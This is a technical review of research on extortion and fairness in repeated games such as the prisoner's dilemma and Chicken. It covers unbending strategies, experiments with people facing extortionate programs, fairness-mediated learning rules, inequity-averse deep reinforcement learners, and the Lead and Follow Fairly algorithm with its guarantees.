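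Chen and Fu also let both players learn, at different speeds. If the unbending player hardly learns, the extortioner becomes fair, and if the extortioner hardly learns, extortion succeeds, as in Press and Dyson. Between these extremes, they report that the unbending player can still enforce fairness if it remains partly unbending, which leaves open how unbending it must be. As in Chicken, the player who does not adapt has an advantage.

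### Conditions for one class of unbending strategies

Chen and Fu found four classes of unbending strategies. The generous strategies belong to class D. For class A, Chen and Fu work out the exact conditions in the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates in this game gives up c, and the other player gains b, which is larger than c. Each player therefore gets b − c if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

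A class A strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after defecting against a cooperator. That leaves two probabilities to choose, q₂ for cooperating again after cooperating alone and q₄ for cooperating after mutual defection. In Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, the conditions are

(b − c)c / (b² + bc − c²) < q₂ < 1 and 0 < q₄ ≤ h,

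where h depends on q₂:

h = (b − c)(1 − q₂)[(b² + bc − c²)q₂ − (b − c)c] / [bc²q₂² − (b − c)(b² − bc − c²)q₂ + (b − c)²(b + c)].

With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, q₂ must be above 3/19, or about 0.16. If q₂ is 3/4, then q₄ can be anything up to 3/8.

Chen and Fu pair such a strategy with a learner that has more options than an extortioner. The learner chooses one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and another after the other player defects. If b/c is at least (1 + √5)/2 (the golden ratio, about 1.618), the learner maximizes its payoff against any class A strategy by always cooperating after the other player cooperates. When b/c is smaller, the learner does best against some class A strategies by always defecting.

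Even above the golden ratio, a learner that moves in small steps may not find the best reply. With b = 4, c = 1, q₂ = 3/4 and q₄ = 5/16, the learner earns 3 by always answering cooperation with cooperation and about 2.22 by constantly defecting. But if it never cooperates after a defection and initially cooperates less than one time in seven after cooperation, cooperating slightly more would lower its payoff, so it drifts to constant defection and stays there. The unbending player then averages about −0.56, although it could guarantee itself 0 by defecting.

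An extortioner avoids this trap, because in this game every extortioner answers cooperation with cooperation more than a quarter of the time. Lowering q₄ to 1/4 removes the trap for other learners too. The class D strategies don't have this problem in the donation game, where a learner of this kind gains by cooperating more wherever it starts.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

The strategy win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. According to Chen and Fu, it is unbending only in versions of the prisoner's dilemma where the two players' total payoff is lower when one exploits the other than when both defect.

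The usual payoffs fail this test because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. Chen and Fu's formula for how often each outcome occurs implies that an extortioner earns about 2.36 from win-stay, lose-shift at x = 3. This rises towards 2.67 as x grows, so the extortioner has no reason to demand less.

Chen and Fu's alternative payoffs are 2 for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. With these payoffs, the extortioner averages about −0.52 at x = 3 and win-stay, lose-shift about −0.17. The extortioner does worse than its victim, and greater demands reduce its payoff. But both would have averaged 0 if they had always defected, so win-stay, lose-shift also lowers its own payoff when it punishes extortion.

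The same strategy can reward extortion in one prisoner's dilemma and punish it in another. Zero-determinant strategies can be defined mathematically for every repeated game with two players and two actions, but some would require probabilities below 0 or above 1, so they could not be played. Chen and Fu's classes of strategies apply only to the prisoner's dilemma, so they do not directly provide a defence against the Bully strategy in the game of Chicken.

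### Extortion among many players

An extortioner that meets many opponents also has the problem of sometimes meeting other extortioners. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion can gain a foothold in a single population only if the population is very small. When two populations play each other, extortion can also emerge in the one that evolves more slowly.

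Chen and Fu illustrate the effect of population size with PSO Gambler, a class A strategy that a computer search tuned to score well. Against an extortioner with x = 2, PSO Gambler gets 1.5 and the extortioner 2. Two PSO Gamblers get 3 each, and two extortioners get 1 each. In a population of N players, selection favours PSO Gambler if

3(N − 2) + 1.5N > 2N + (N − 2),

which simplifies to N > 8/3. With only two players, the extortioner wins because it outscores the one opponent it has. With three or more, the high payoffs that PSO Gamblers get from each other outweigh this.

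*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament in which 204 strategies played each other in matches of 2,000 rounds. Three fixed extortioners each won about 86% of their matches but scored only about 1.8 points a round, finishing 200th, 201st and 202nd. Tit-for-tat won none of its matches but came 69th with 2.64 points a round, and PSO Gambler came fourth with 2.91. Most of the leading strategies had been trained by computer. They cooperated with strong opponents while extorting some weak ones, so a strategy can evidently resist extortion without being fair to everyone.

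In some models, players interact only with their neighbours. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) placed 100 players on a square grid, each playing against its four nearest neighbours. The players were constant cooperators, extortioners or PSO Gamblers. At each step, a randomly chosen player died and a neighbour's strategy took its place, with higher-scoring neighbours slightly more likely to spread their strategy. Occasional mutations kept all three strategies in the population.

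With x = 4, PSO Gambler became the most common strategy in the long run, followed by constant cooperation. Extortioners made up less than a third of the population. Without PSO Gambler, extortioners with a large enough x could make up half. Neighbours tend to share a strategy, which helps cooperators but leaves extortioners next to each other, where they earn 1. Chen and colleagues assumed that payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread, and their formulas also assume that mutations are rare. Their results therefore show which strategies selection favours, but not how large the differences would be if payoffs mattered more.

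### People who face extortionate programs

In theory, a person who wants to earn as much as possible should learn to cooperate fully with an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. Against every program, they would have earned the most by always cooperating.

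Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did.

| Program | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

People cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion did not cooperate at all. Against the strong extortioner, which used x = 3, cooperating 10 percentage points less reduced a participant's earnings by about €0.011 a round and the program's by €0.029. The ratio of these losses, 2.6, is close to the theoretical value of 3.

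*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data for changes in behaviour over time. People cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time against the strongly generous program but only 33.3% against the strongly extortionate one. A learner that responds only to its own payoff should have moved towards cooperation in both cases. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learning rule that also pursues fairness reproduces the difference.

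Slow learning alone does not explain the gap, because the generous programs were just as complicated and rewarded cooperation about as well. Participants cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone who simply returns the opponent's last move will cooperate less with a program that defects more, without needing to recognise extortion. But more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions, so the refusals probably reflect both habit and a sense of fairness.

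### When people know that the opponent is a computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. They varied the length of the game and whether participants knew they were playing a computer.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
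| **Not told** | Generous program earns more | Generous program earns more |
| **Told** | No significant difference in earnings | Extortionate program earns more |

In the long game with informed participants, the extortionate program's average payoff was 2.94 and the generous one's was 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. People facing extortion cooperated in 56.3% of the first 100 rounds and 75.7% of the last 100, much as a payoff-seeking learner would. The generous program received about as much cooperation overall, but it had no protection against people who kept defecting. Against a constant defector it would average about 0.69, whereas the extortionate program can hardly fall below 1.

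In this experiment, the difference in cooperation disappeared only when participants knew they faced a computer and had time to learn, as in the 500-round game. In the 60-round game, informed participants still cooperated significantly more with the generous program. McAvoy and colleagues' summary, that the difference disappears when people know they face a computer, is therefore true only of the longer game.

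It is less clear why knowing that the opponent is a computer matters. People may not care whether a machine treats them fairly, or they may see no point in trying to teach it a lesson. The second explanation fits Press and Dyson's argument that refusal makes sense only if the extortioner might change. However, Wang and colleagues told participants that they were playing a computer, so the study doesn't show how people would treat a human who used a fixed strategy. Participants who weren't told they were playing a computer held back cooperation even over 500 rounds, although the program never changed its strategy.

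### People who extort other people

Refusing is more likely to work against a human extortioner, who can give way, but the incentives may favour the extortioner. *Outlearning extortioners* describes experiments from *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, in which some players could earn a bonus for being more competitive. Their opponents sometimes stopped trying to discipline them and accepted the loss, though occasional defections still reduced the extortioners' payoffs. Unequal power has a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortionate strategies readily emerge once players differ in strategic power.

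The success of extortion also depends on how clearly the other player can see the demand. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* studies an asymmetric game in which the second player chose a probability of cooperating. Some first players could see this probability, while others saw only the resulting moves. Extortionate second players who cooperated often enough (more than 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the version) got more cooperation when the probability was visible. In the ultimatum game, responders gained when proposers could see their thresholds. In this game, visibility helped the player making the demand because the other player could see that accepting was worthwhile.

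## Learning rules that pursue fairness as well as payoff

Chen and Fu's unbending strategies are fixed in advance and apply only to the prisoner's dilemma. A player can instead learn its strategy during play, and the outcome then depends on its objective. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learners, which try to raise only their own payoff, with learners that pursue both a higher total payoff and equality. They call the second rule fairness-mediated team learning, and it is the rule that reproduced people's reluctance to cooperate with extortionate programs. Below, a fair learner is a player that uses this rule.

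### How the rule works

Each player has a strategy of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After a long game, one of the players considers a change:

1. It draws a new strategy close to its current one, in which each probability differs by at most 0.1.
2. It compares the average payoffs both players would get under the new strategy with those they get now, assuming that the other player does not change.
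3. A selfish learner switches if its own payoff would rise. A fair learner first picks one of two goals at random, either raising the total of the two payoffs or narrowing the gap between them. It switches if the new strategy does better on that goal.

The gap decides how often the fair learner picks each goal. It picks the total with probability

exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

where σ is its tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, it always picks the total when payoffs are equal, 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 14% when it is 0.2 and 1% when it is 0.3. The Q-learners that Zhang and colleagues studied in the ultimatum game also had two goals, but their weight on fairness stayed the same however unequal the payoffs were.

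A conditional follower has a fairness threshold, V, which is the lowest payoff it will accept. A fair learner has no such threshold and shifts gradually instead. As the gap between payoffs widens, the fair learner becomes less likely to accept changes that raise the total and more likely to accept changes that close the gap. It also closes gaps that favour it, whereas a conditional follower may take all it can from an opponent that gives way.

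Chicken against Bully illustrates the difference. A driver that swerves in a share s of rounds earns 0.25s, while Bully earns s. Swerving more often raises the total, and swerving less often narrows the gap. A fair learner with σ = 0.1 should therefore hover around the point where it picks each goal half the time. The gap there is about 0.12, which means the learner swerves in about 16% of rounds and earns about 0.04, while Bully earns about 0.16. The learner swerves less often than it would by following the coin, which gave the two drivers 0.125 and 0.5, but it never stops swerving entirely.

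Narrowing the gap also differs from the egalitarian rule, which prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.4, 0.4). At (0.5, 1), a fair learner with σ = 0.1 would almost always try to narrow the gap. If small changes led to (0.4, 0.4), it would make them, even though both players would get lower payoffs.

### Escaping mutual defection

McAvoy and colleagues mainly tested the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, so each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. They started 100,000 pairs from random strategies and let each pair learn until neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. About 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was a fair learner, more than 99% of pairs reached an efficient outcome.

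The fair learner can bring this about even if both players start by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never leave.

1. Payoffs are equal at first, so the fair learner tries to raise the total. Cooperating costs it 1 and gives the other player 2, so it begins to cooperate occasionally.
2. It soon falls behind. If it cooperates in 5% of rounds, it averages −0.05 and its opponent 0.10. At that gap, it tries to restore equality about two times in three, which keeps its losses small.
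3. Because the opponent never cooperates, the fair learner's response to cooperation has no effect on payoffs yet. A single change can alter several probabilities at once, so this response can shift along with changes that the learner accepts for other reasons.
4. Eventually the fair learner may become much more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If it reacts only to the other player's last move, a difference of more than 50 percentage points is enough. Cooperating then costs the opponent 1 but brings back more than 1 on average, so a selfish opponent starts to cooperate.
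5. Suppose the opponent now always cooperates and the fair learner does so 70% of the time. The fair learner earns 1.3 and its opponent 0.4. A selfish learner would try to keep this lead, but the fair learner cooperates more to reduce it.

Without planning any of this, the fair learner accepts a small loss to raise the total payoff, and its preference for equality keeps the loss from growing while the opponent has time to respond. If the opponent never responds, the loss continues. By the same calculation as for Bully, a fair learner facing a constant defector would cooperate in about 4% of rounds and average about −0.04, slightly below its security value of 0.

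### Results in other games

The efficient outcome is harder to find when it requires taking turns. In one such game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 0.5. This is a harmony game because cooperating is best whatever the other player does. More than 99% of pairs of selfish learners settled on mutual cooperation, earning 1 each. When one learner in the pair was fair, more than 99% of pairs learned to take turns cooperating, which raised the average payoff to 1.25 each.

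The next table shows how often pairs reached an approximately efficient outcome and how often they reached an approximately fair one. McAvoy and colleagues call Chicken the snowdrift game, and swerving counts as cooperating.

| Game | Efficient, two selfish learners | Efficient, one fair learner | Fair, two selfish learners | Fair, one fair learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
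| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, lone cooperation lowers the total | 3% | 20% | >99% | >99% |
| Stag hunt, lone cooperation raises the total | 63% | 90% | >99% | >99% |
| Stag hunt, lone cooperation lowers the total | 38% | 60% | >99% | >99% |
| Chicken, mutual swerving is best | 25% | 98% | 27% | >99% |
| Chicken, taking turns is best | >99% | >99% | 22% | >99% |
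| Hero game | >99% | >99% | 32% | >99% |

The hero game, like Bach or Stravinsky, has two good outcomes, and each player prefers a different one. Two selfish learners usually settle on one of them permanently, as they do in Chicken, so one player does better in every round. A fair learner gets its partner to take turns.

In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. In the harder version, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 3. Starting from mutual defection, a player who cooperates alone lowers the total from 4 to 3 and makes equal payoffs unequal, so a fair learner has no reason to change. Two fair learners can also get stuck there, because they would have to change together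 and each considers only its own changes. The fair rule helps in this game mainly by making the pair less likely to reach mutual defection.

These success rates depend partly on tuning. McAvoy and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.01 to 1 in each game and usually kept the one that earned the fair learner the most against a selfish learner. They report similar results with a single tolerance of 0.25 throughout. The simulated players also judged every change by exact long-run payoffs, both their own and the other player's, which real learners would have to estimate.

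### Why the rule needs both goals

McAvoy and colleagues also tested the parts of the rule separately in the donation game, always against a selfish learner.

- A learner that pursued only the total usually ended up cooperating unconditionally while the other player defected. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total even if the other player never returns it, so this learner has no reason to stop.
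- A learner that pursued only equality got equal payoffs, but often low ones. Two defectors are already equal.
- A learner that combined equality with its own payoff did about as well as a selfish learner. When both players defect, cooperating alone lowers its payoff and creates a gap, so neither goal gives it a reason to try.

The third result matters most for fairness thresholds. Refusing unequal outcomes protects a learner from exploitation but is not enough to make it cooperate. The learner must also risk a first offer, and in this rule its concern for the total payoff leads it to do so.

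The same design can enforce an unfair split. McAvoy and colleagues built a learner that tries to raise the total payoff when its own payoff is at least twice the other player's, and otherwise tries to reach that ratio. Against selfish learners in the donation game, it averaged 1.18 and they averaged 0.59. Selfish learners come to accept a two-to-one split much as they do an equal one.

### Competition between learning rules

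Users might still choose selfish learning, or evolution might favour it, if it earns more. To test this, McAvoy and colleagues modelled a population in which rules with above-average payoffs spread. They measured each rule's payoff after a set number of learning steps.

In the donation game, selfish learning takes over if the players have had fewer than about 20 steps, because the fair learner has not yet made up its early losses. With somewhat more steps, the winner depends on which rule is more common at the start. After about 60 steps, the fair rule takes over from any starting mix, even if only one player in a thousand uses it at first.

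The fair rule spreads even though a selfish learner never earns less than its fair partner. Two selfish learners usually end up defecting, so given enough time, a fair learner earns more against a selfish partner than another selfish learner would. Tit-for-tat had a similar advantage over the extortioners in Knight and colleagues' tournament.

This advantage disappears in the hero game and in versions of Chicken where taking turns is best, such as the one with payoffs of 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0. If two selfish drivers settle on one of them always swerving, their average payoff is the same as if they took turns. Chance decides which driver swerves, so a selfish driver can expect the same payoff as a fair one, and selection based on average payoffs does not favour fairness. Over shorter periods, selfish learners do better because fair learners take longer to settle. In the Chicken simulations, fair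 learners also sometimes settled on mutual swerving, which has a lower average payoff than taking turns, so either rule could persist if it was common enough.

All these games repeat the same payoff table in every round. In a stochastic game, actions also change the situation the players face next. Earlier work on stochastic games mostly built a concern for fairness into the agents' rewards. McAvoy, Sehwag, Hilbe and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, instead look for strategies that let one agent, the "enforcer", make a fair and efficient outcome the other agent's best choice.

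### Envy and guilt in deep learners

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality to deep reinforcement learners, which use a neural network to choose actions. Their agents move around a grid, see the part of it near them, and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. An agent that has just eaten is not necessarily richer than one that ate a moment earlier, so comparing rewards step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time. Agent j's total is

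eⱼ = γλ × (previous eⱼ) + rⱼ

where rⱼ is its latest reward, γ is the discount factor and λ adds further fading. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from the reward

rᵢ − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents. As in Fehr and Schmidt's model, a is the dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

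The two terms have different effects even in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, for which *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) sets out the payoffs. With the usual payoffs, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5b, so an agent with b above 0.4 would rather cooperate too. Being exploited is worth −5a, so envy makes an agent less willing to cooperate with a defector. Envy can support cooperation only if the agent can act against those with higher payoffs.

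Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In both, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Agents with guilt did well, and groups of five typically had two that cleaned consistently. Cleaning makes more apples available to the others, so it reduces a guilty agent's lead. Envy did not help, because a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

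In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. A single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable. With a = 5, the strength of envy that worked best, the envious agent loses 12.5 points in a step when it is ten points behind one of the other four agents. It loses much less by issuing a fine, which wipes out the lead, so it fines agents that eat too fast. But these fines greatly reduced the group's reward. Guilt brought only a small improvement, because an agent's lead in this game depends heavily on where the apples happen to be.

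The timing of these penalties also mattered. The benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Overeating and neglecting the river do most of their damage later, and the penalties work by punishing such behaviour immediately.

Envy can also be purely destructive. In a two-agent game where one agent had twice as many apples as the other, the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples.

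Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required guilt in most or all of the group. An agent that earns less than free riders incurs no guilt penalty, so guilt gives it no reason to act against them. In this respect, guilt is the opposite of a fairness threshold, because it limits what an agent takes from others but not what they take from it. Envy is closer to a threshold, but an envious agent gives up some payoff each time it fines another, as a responder does when rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game.

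### Looking ahead instead of back

The running totals count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if it is about to eat. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used expected future rewards instead. For two agents with positive expected returns, their basic formula is

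(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on the agent's own return. With equal weights, this formula covers three of the fairness standards described earlier, except that it measures returns from zero. It ranks outcomes by their sum when ρ is 1, by their product as ρ approaches 0, and by the smaller return as ρ becomes very negative. Wei and colleagues report higher total rewards and more equality in Cleanup and Harvest than inequity-averse agents achieved.

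In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the agents of Hughes and colleagues with a different learning algorithm and found two serious failures. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group ended with a total of −1,935. In Cleanup with five agents, a strong dislike of being ahead made them stop eating, because any agent that ate appeared at once to be ahead of those cleaning.

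Mohamed and colleagues changed how agents compare themselves with others. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards. It uses that prediction to judge how well it would do in another agent's position, including the rewards it could expect later, so it no longer needs to know the others' actual rewards. In Cleanup, each of the five agents trained this way ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

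The most productive group in the same tests consisted of benevolent agents, which gained when the others' average reward rose. Together they earned 1,530, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

The inequity-averse group earned about 12% less in total but divided its earnings almost equally. As in McAvoy and colleagues' tests, agents whose objectives included others' payoffs but not equality could leave some members of the group doing the work for the rest.

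Looking ahead can also reduce cooperation. When agents could see only the area around them, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. They judged each other's prospects from views of different parts of the map and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

Equal payoffs are a poor measure of fairness when agents have different opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets only those five years and the partner gets three. An agent that compares raw payoffs would conclude that the betrayer is at a disadvantage.

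Demir and colleagues found the same problem in a version of Harvest where half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other half earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. Under a related method that rewards agents for keeping their payoffs close to the group's, the low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game.

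Their remedy is to measure each agent's running total against its own range:

(current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

This approach resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which also judges an agent's gain against the most it could get. Together with other changes, including weights that can differ between agents, the approach led to more cooperation in Harvest and removed the incentive to target high earners. But the range comes from experience, so an agent that others have always exploited may never have seen a high payoff and could appear to be doing well by its own standard.

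McAvoy and colleagues modify their learner for unequal partners. In one donation game, cooperating costs either player 1, but one player's help is worth 2 and the other's is worth 5, so mutual cooperation pays 4 to one player and 1 to the other. The modified learner calculates how much each player's payoff would change if the two swapped strategies, rather than comparing their payoffs directly. Swapping changes nothing when both cooperate, so the outcome counts as fair despite the gap. Against a selfish learner, this version reached fair and efficient outcomes in more than 99% of runs. An egalitarian would still consider mutual cooperation unfair to the player who gets 1.

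### Passing on the gains from defection

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) replaces guilt with an exchange between agents. When one agent defects against a cooperator, the two compare rewards and adjust them by the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector's 5 becomes 0 and the cooperator's 0 becomes 5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator it earns 3 and defecting earns 0, while against a defector it earns 5 and defecting earns 1.

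The exchange changes behaviour only if the defector learns from the adjusted reward. An agent that ignores the adjustment still learns that defecting against a cooperator earns 5, so a cooperator facing one needs another reason to stop cooperating.

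## Lead and Follow Fairly: an algorithm with a fairness threshold

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* introduces Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), an algorithm that lets an agent hold out for a fair share without changing its opponent's rewards. LAFF learns to earn as much as it can against each kind of opponent, and it will bully an opponent that gives way, but it won't follow a bully.

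### Two predecessors that give way to bullies

Manipulator, which Powers and Shoham published in 2005, begins as a leader, playing the fixed strategy that would earn it the most against an opponent that best-responds. If this earns less than expected, it switches to learning, with a safeguard against very low payoffs. In Chicken, it can start by refusing to swerve, but if the other driver never swerves either, it learns to swerve.

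S++ makes the same retreat in smaller steps. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) gives it a set of ready-made strategies called experts. For the prisoner's dilemma, the set consists of four leaders and eight followers. Each expert has a potential, which is the payoff it could reasonably be expected to bring. The algorithm also has an aspiration, as described earlier, which starts at the highest potential and falls when payoffs are below it. S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration, so it tries those with lower potential only after those with higher potential have fallen short.

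Crandall judged such algorithms by their disappointment, which is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start, allowing for how the opponent would have reacted. Across ten games and twelve opponents, with payoffs between 0 and 1, S++ had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds.

But swerving is the best any expert can do against a driver who never swerves, so an agent that gives way to Bully has no disappointment. Bully gets its way once the agent's aspiration falls far enough. Crandall observed this delay in EEE++, a related algorithm that uses the same aspiration. Over the first 100 rounds, EEE++ did worse against Bully than the version without an aspiration, but it improved quickly once its aspiration had fallen far enough.

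### Opponents and benchmarks

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF for opponents that keep to a fixed strategy, opponents that learn, and opponents that might do anything. For each kind they set a benchmark, the average payoff that a good algorithm should approach.

| Opponent | What it does | Benchmark | Benchmark in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last few rounds | The best average available against that rule | Depends on the rule |
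| Unconditional follower | Learns a best response to anything | The best enforceable payoff for a bully | 1 |
| Conditional follower | Learns a best response if it gets its egalitarian share | The agent's own egalitarian share | 0.625 |
| Adversarial | Anything, even reacting to the agent's current strategy | The security value | 0.25 |

LAFF is given both agents' payoffs but is not told in advance which kind it faces. The agents can coordinate using a random signal that both can see, such as the coin toss in the earlier example.

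### Four experts and a schedule

LAFF also works by switching among experts, but it has only four, and two of them watch for exploitation.

- Conditional Follower learns a best response by optimistic Q-learning, a variant that favours actions it has rarely tried. It regularly compares its average payoff with V − R(τ)/τ, where V is its fairness threshold, τ is the number of rounds it has been active, and R(τ) is an upper bound on how much regret Q-learning should have built up by then. If the average is lower than this, slow learning cannot explain it. The expert then stops following and plays like Egalitarian Leader, and it keeps doing so whenever LAFF uses it again.
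- Bully Leader plays its half of the enforceable outcome that is best for itself and punishes an opponent that deviates.
- Egalitarian Leader plays its half of the egalitarian outcome and punishes deviations for only as many rounds as necessary. With a small safety margin, this means no rounds in Chicken and two in the prisoner's dilemma. It waits that many rounds before it starts punishing, so the opponent does not suffer for moves it made before the offer.
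- Conditional Maximin plays the strategy that guarantees its security value. It monitors the opponent's payoff instead of its own, and if this rises above roughly the opponent's egalitarian share, it plays like Egalitarian Leader for the rest of the game.

Without its check, Conditional Maximin would always swerve in Chicken, which is as profitable for a bully as facing a follower.

LAFF goes through these experts in a fixed order: Conditional Follower, Bully Leader, Conditional Follower, Egalitarian Leader, Conditional Follower, Conditional Maximin. The first two have the bully's payoff as their target, the next two the egalitarian share, and the fifth the security value. After every H rounds, LAFF moves on to the next expert if

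average payoff since the last switch < target − B(τ)

where B(τ) is an allowance for bad luck and slow learning that shrinks the longer the expert has been active. LAFF never goes back to an earlier place in the order, and it has nowhere to go after the sixth.

The targets fall because an algorithm that started with a low target might never find out that it could do better. If Conditional Maximin came first, it would earn the security value, meet its target and keep running, even against an opponent willing to cooperate. Conditional Follower appears more than once because a fixed opponent may offer more than a bully could get, or an amount between what a bully could get and the egalitarian share. The third appearance matters mainly when V is below the egalitarian share, since otherwise Conditional Follower refuses the offers that this target is meant for.

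### Three opponents in Chicken

The table shows how LAFF moves through its schedule when it plays Chicken with V = 0.625 against the three opponents described earlier: a driver who never swerves, a copycat that repeats LAFF's last move, and a learner that accepts anything. The game is long enough for the allowances to become small. Following the coin means swerving on heads and going straight on tails.

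| Expert | Target | Driver who never swerves | Copycat | Learner that accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Follower | 1 | Learns to swerve for 0.25, detects exploitation, follows the coin, moves on | Learns to alternate for 0.625, moves on | Moves on unless it already earns about 1 |
| Bully Leader | 1 | Crashes for 0, moves on | Crashes for 0, moves on | Goes straight for 1, stays |
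| Conditional Follower | 0.625 | Follows the coin for 0.125, moves on | Alternates for 0.625, stays | |
| Egalitarian Leader | 0.625 | Follows the coin for 0.125, moves on | | |
| Conditional Follower | 0.25 | Follows the coin for 0.125, moves on | | |
| Conditional Maximin | None | Swerves, sees the other driver earn 1, follows the coin from then on | | |

The driver who never swerves gets 0.5 a round and LAFF gets 0.125, as in the earlier calculation of the loss from refusing. LAFF takes this loss for as long as the other driver keeps refusing to swerve.

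The copycat also loses some payoff, although it does nothing unfair, because both drivers crash while LAFF tests whether the copycat can be bullied. Two copies of LAFF can also crash while testing each other before both lower their targets to 0.625 and start taking turns.

LAFF leaves the third opponent with 0.25 a round, an outcome it would reject if the roles were reversed.

### What the theorem guarantees

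The test for non-exploitability outlined earlier applies to opponents with bounded memory. Let v be the best average payoff LAFF could get against such an opponent, f the opponent's egalitarian share, and m what the opponent would earn if LAFF played its safe strategy. LAFF is non-exploitable with threshold V and margin η if, whenever

v < V − η and m > f,

the opponent has linear regret against the benchmark f + c for every c above 0. For the driver who never swerves, v is 0.25, m is 1 and f is 0.625. Its eventual average of 0.5 gives it regret of about (0.125 + c)T over T rounds.

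DiGiovanni and Tewari proved that LAFF has this property, with probability at least 1 − 6δ, if the game has an enforceable egalitarian outcome and the margin η is large enough. The designer chooses δ, which can be small. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, LAFF's own regret against its target opponents is at most of the order

(S A log(T²/δ))^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where S is the number of situations LAFF can tell apart and A is its number of actions. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like T^(−1/3). Apart from the logarithm, a game has to be eight times as long to halve it.

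The target opponents are followers with a threshold of either zero or their egalitarian share, bounded-memory opponents that offer LAFF at least V, and adversaries whose payoff LAFF's safe strategy would keep somewhat below their egalitarian share. No algorithm could guarantee that it will accept its security value from every opponent and also refuse it from bullies.

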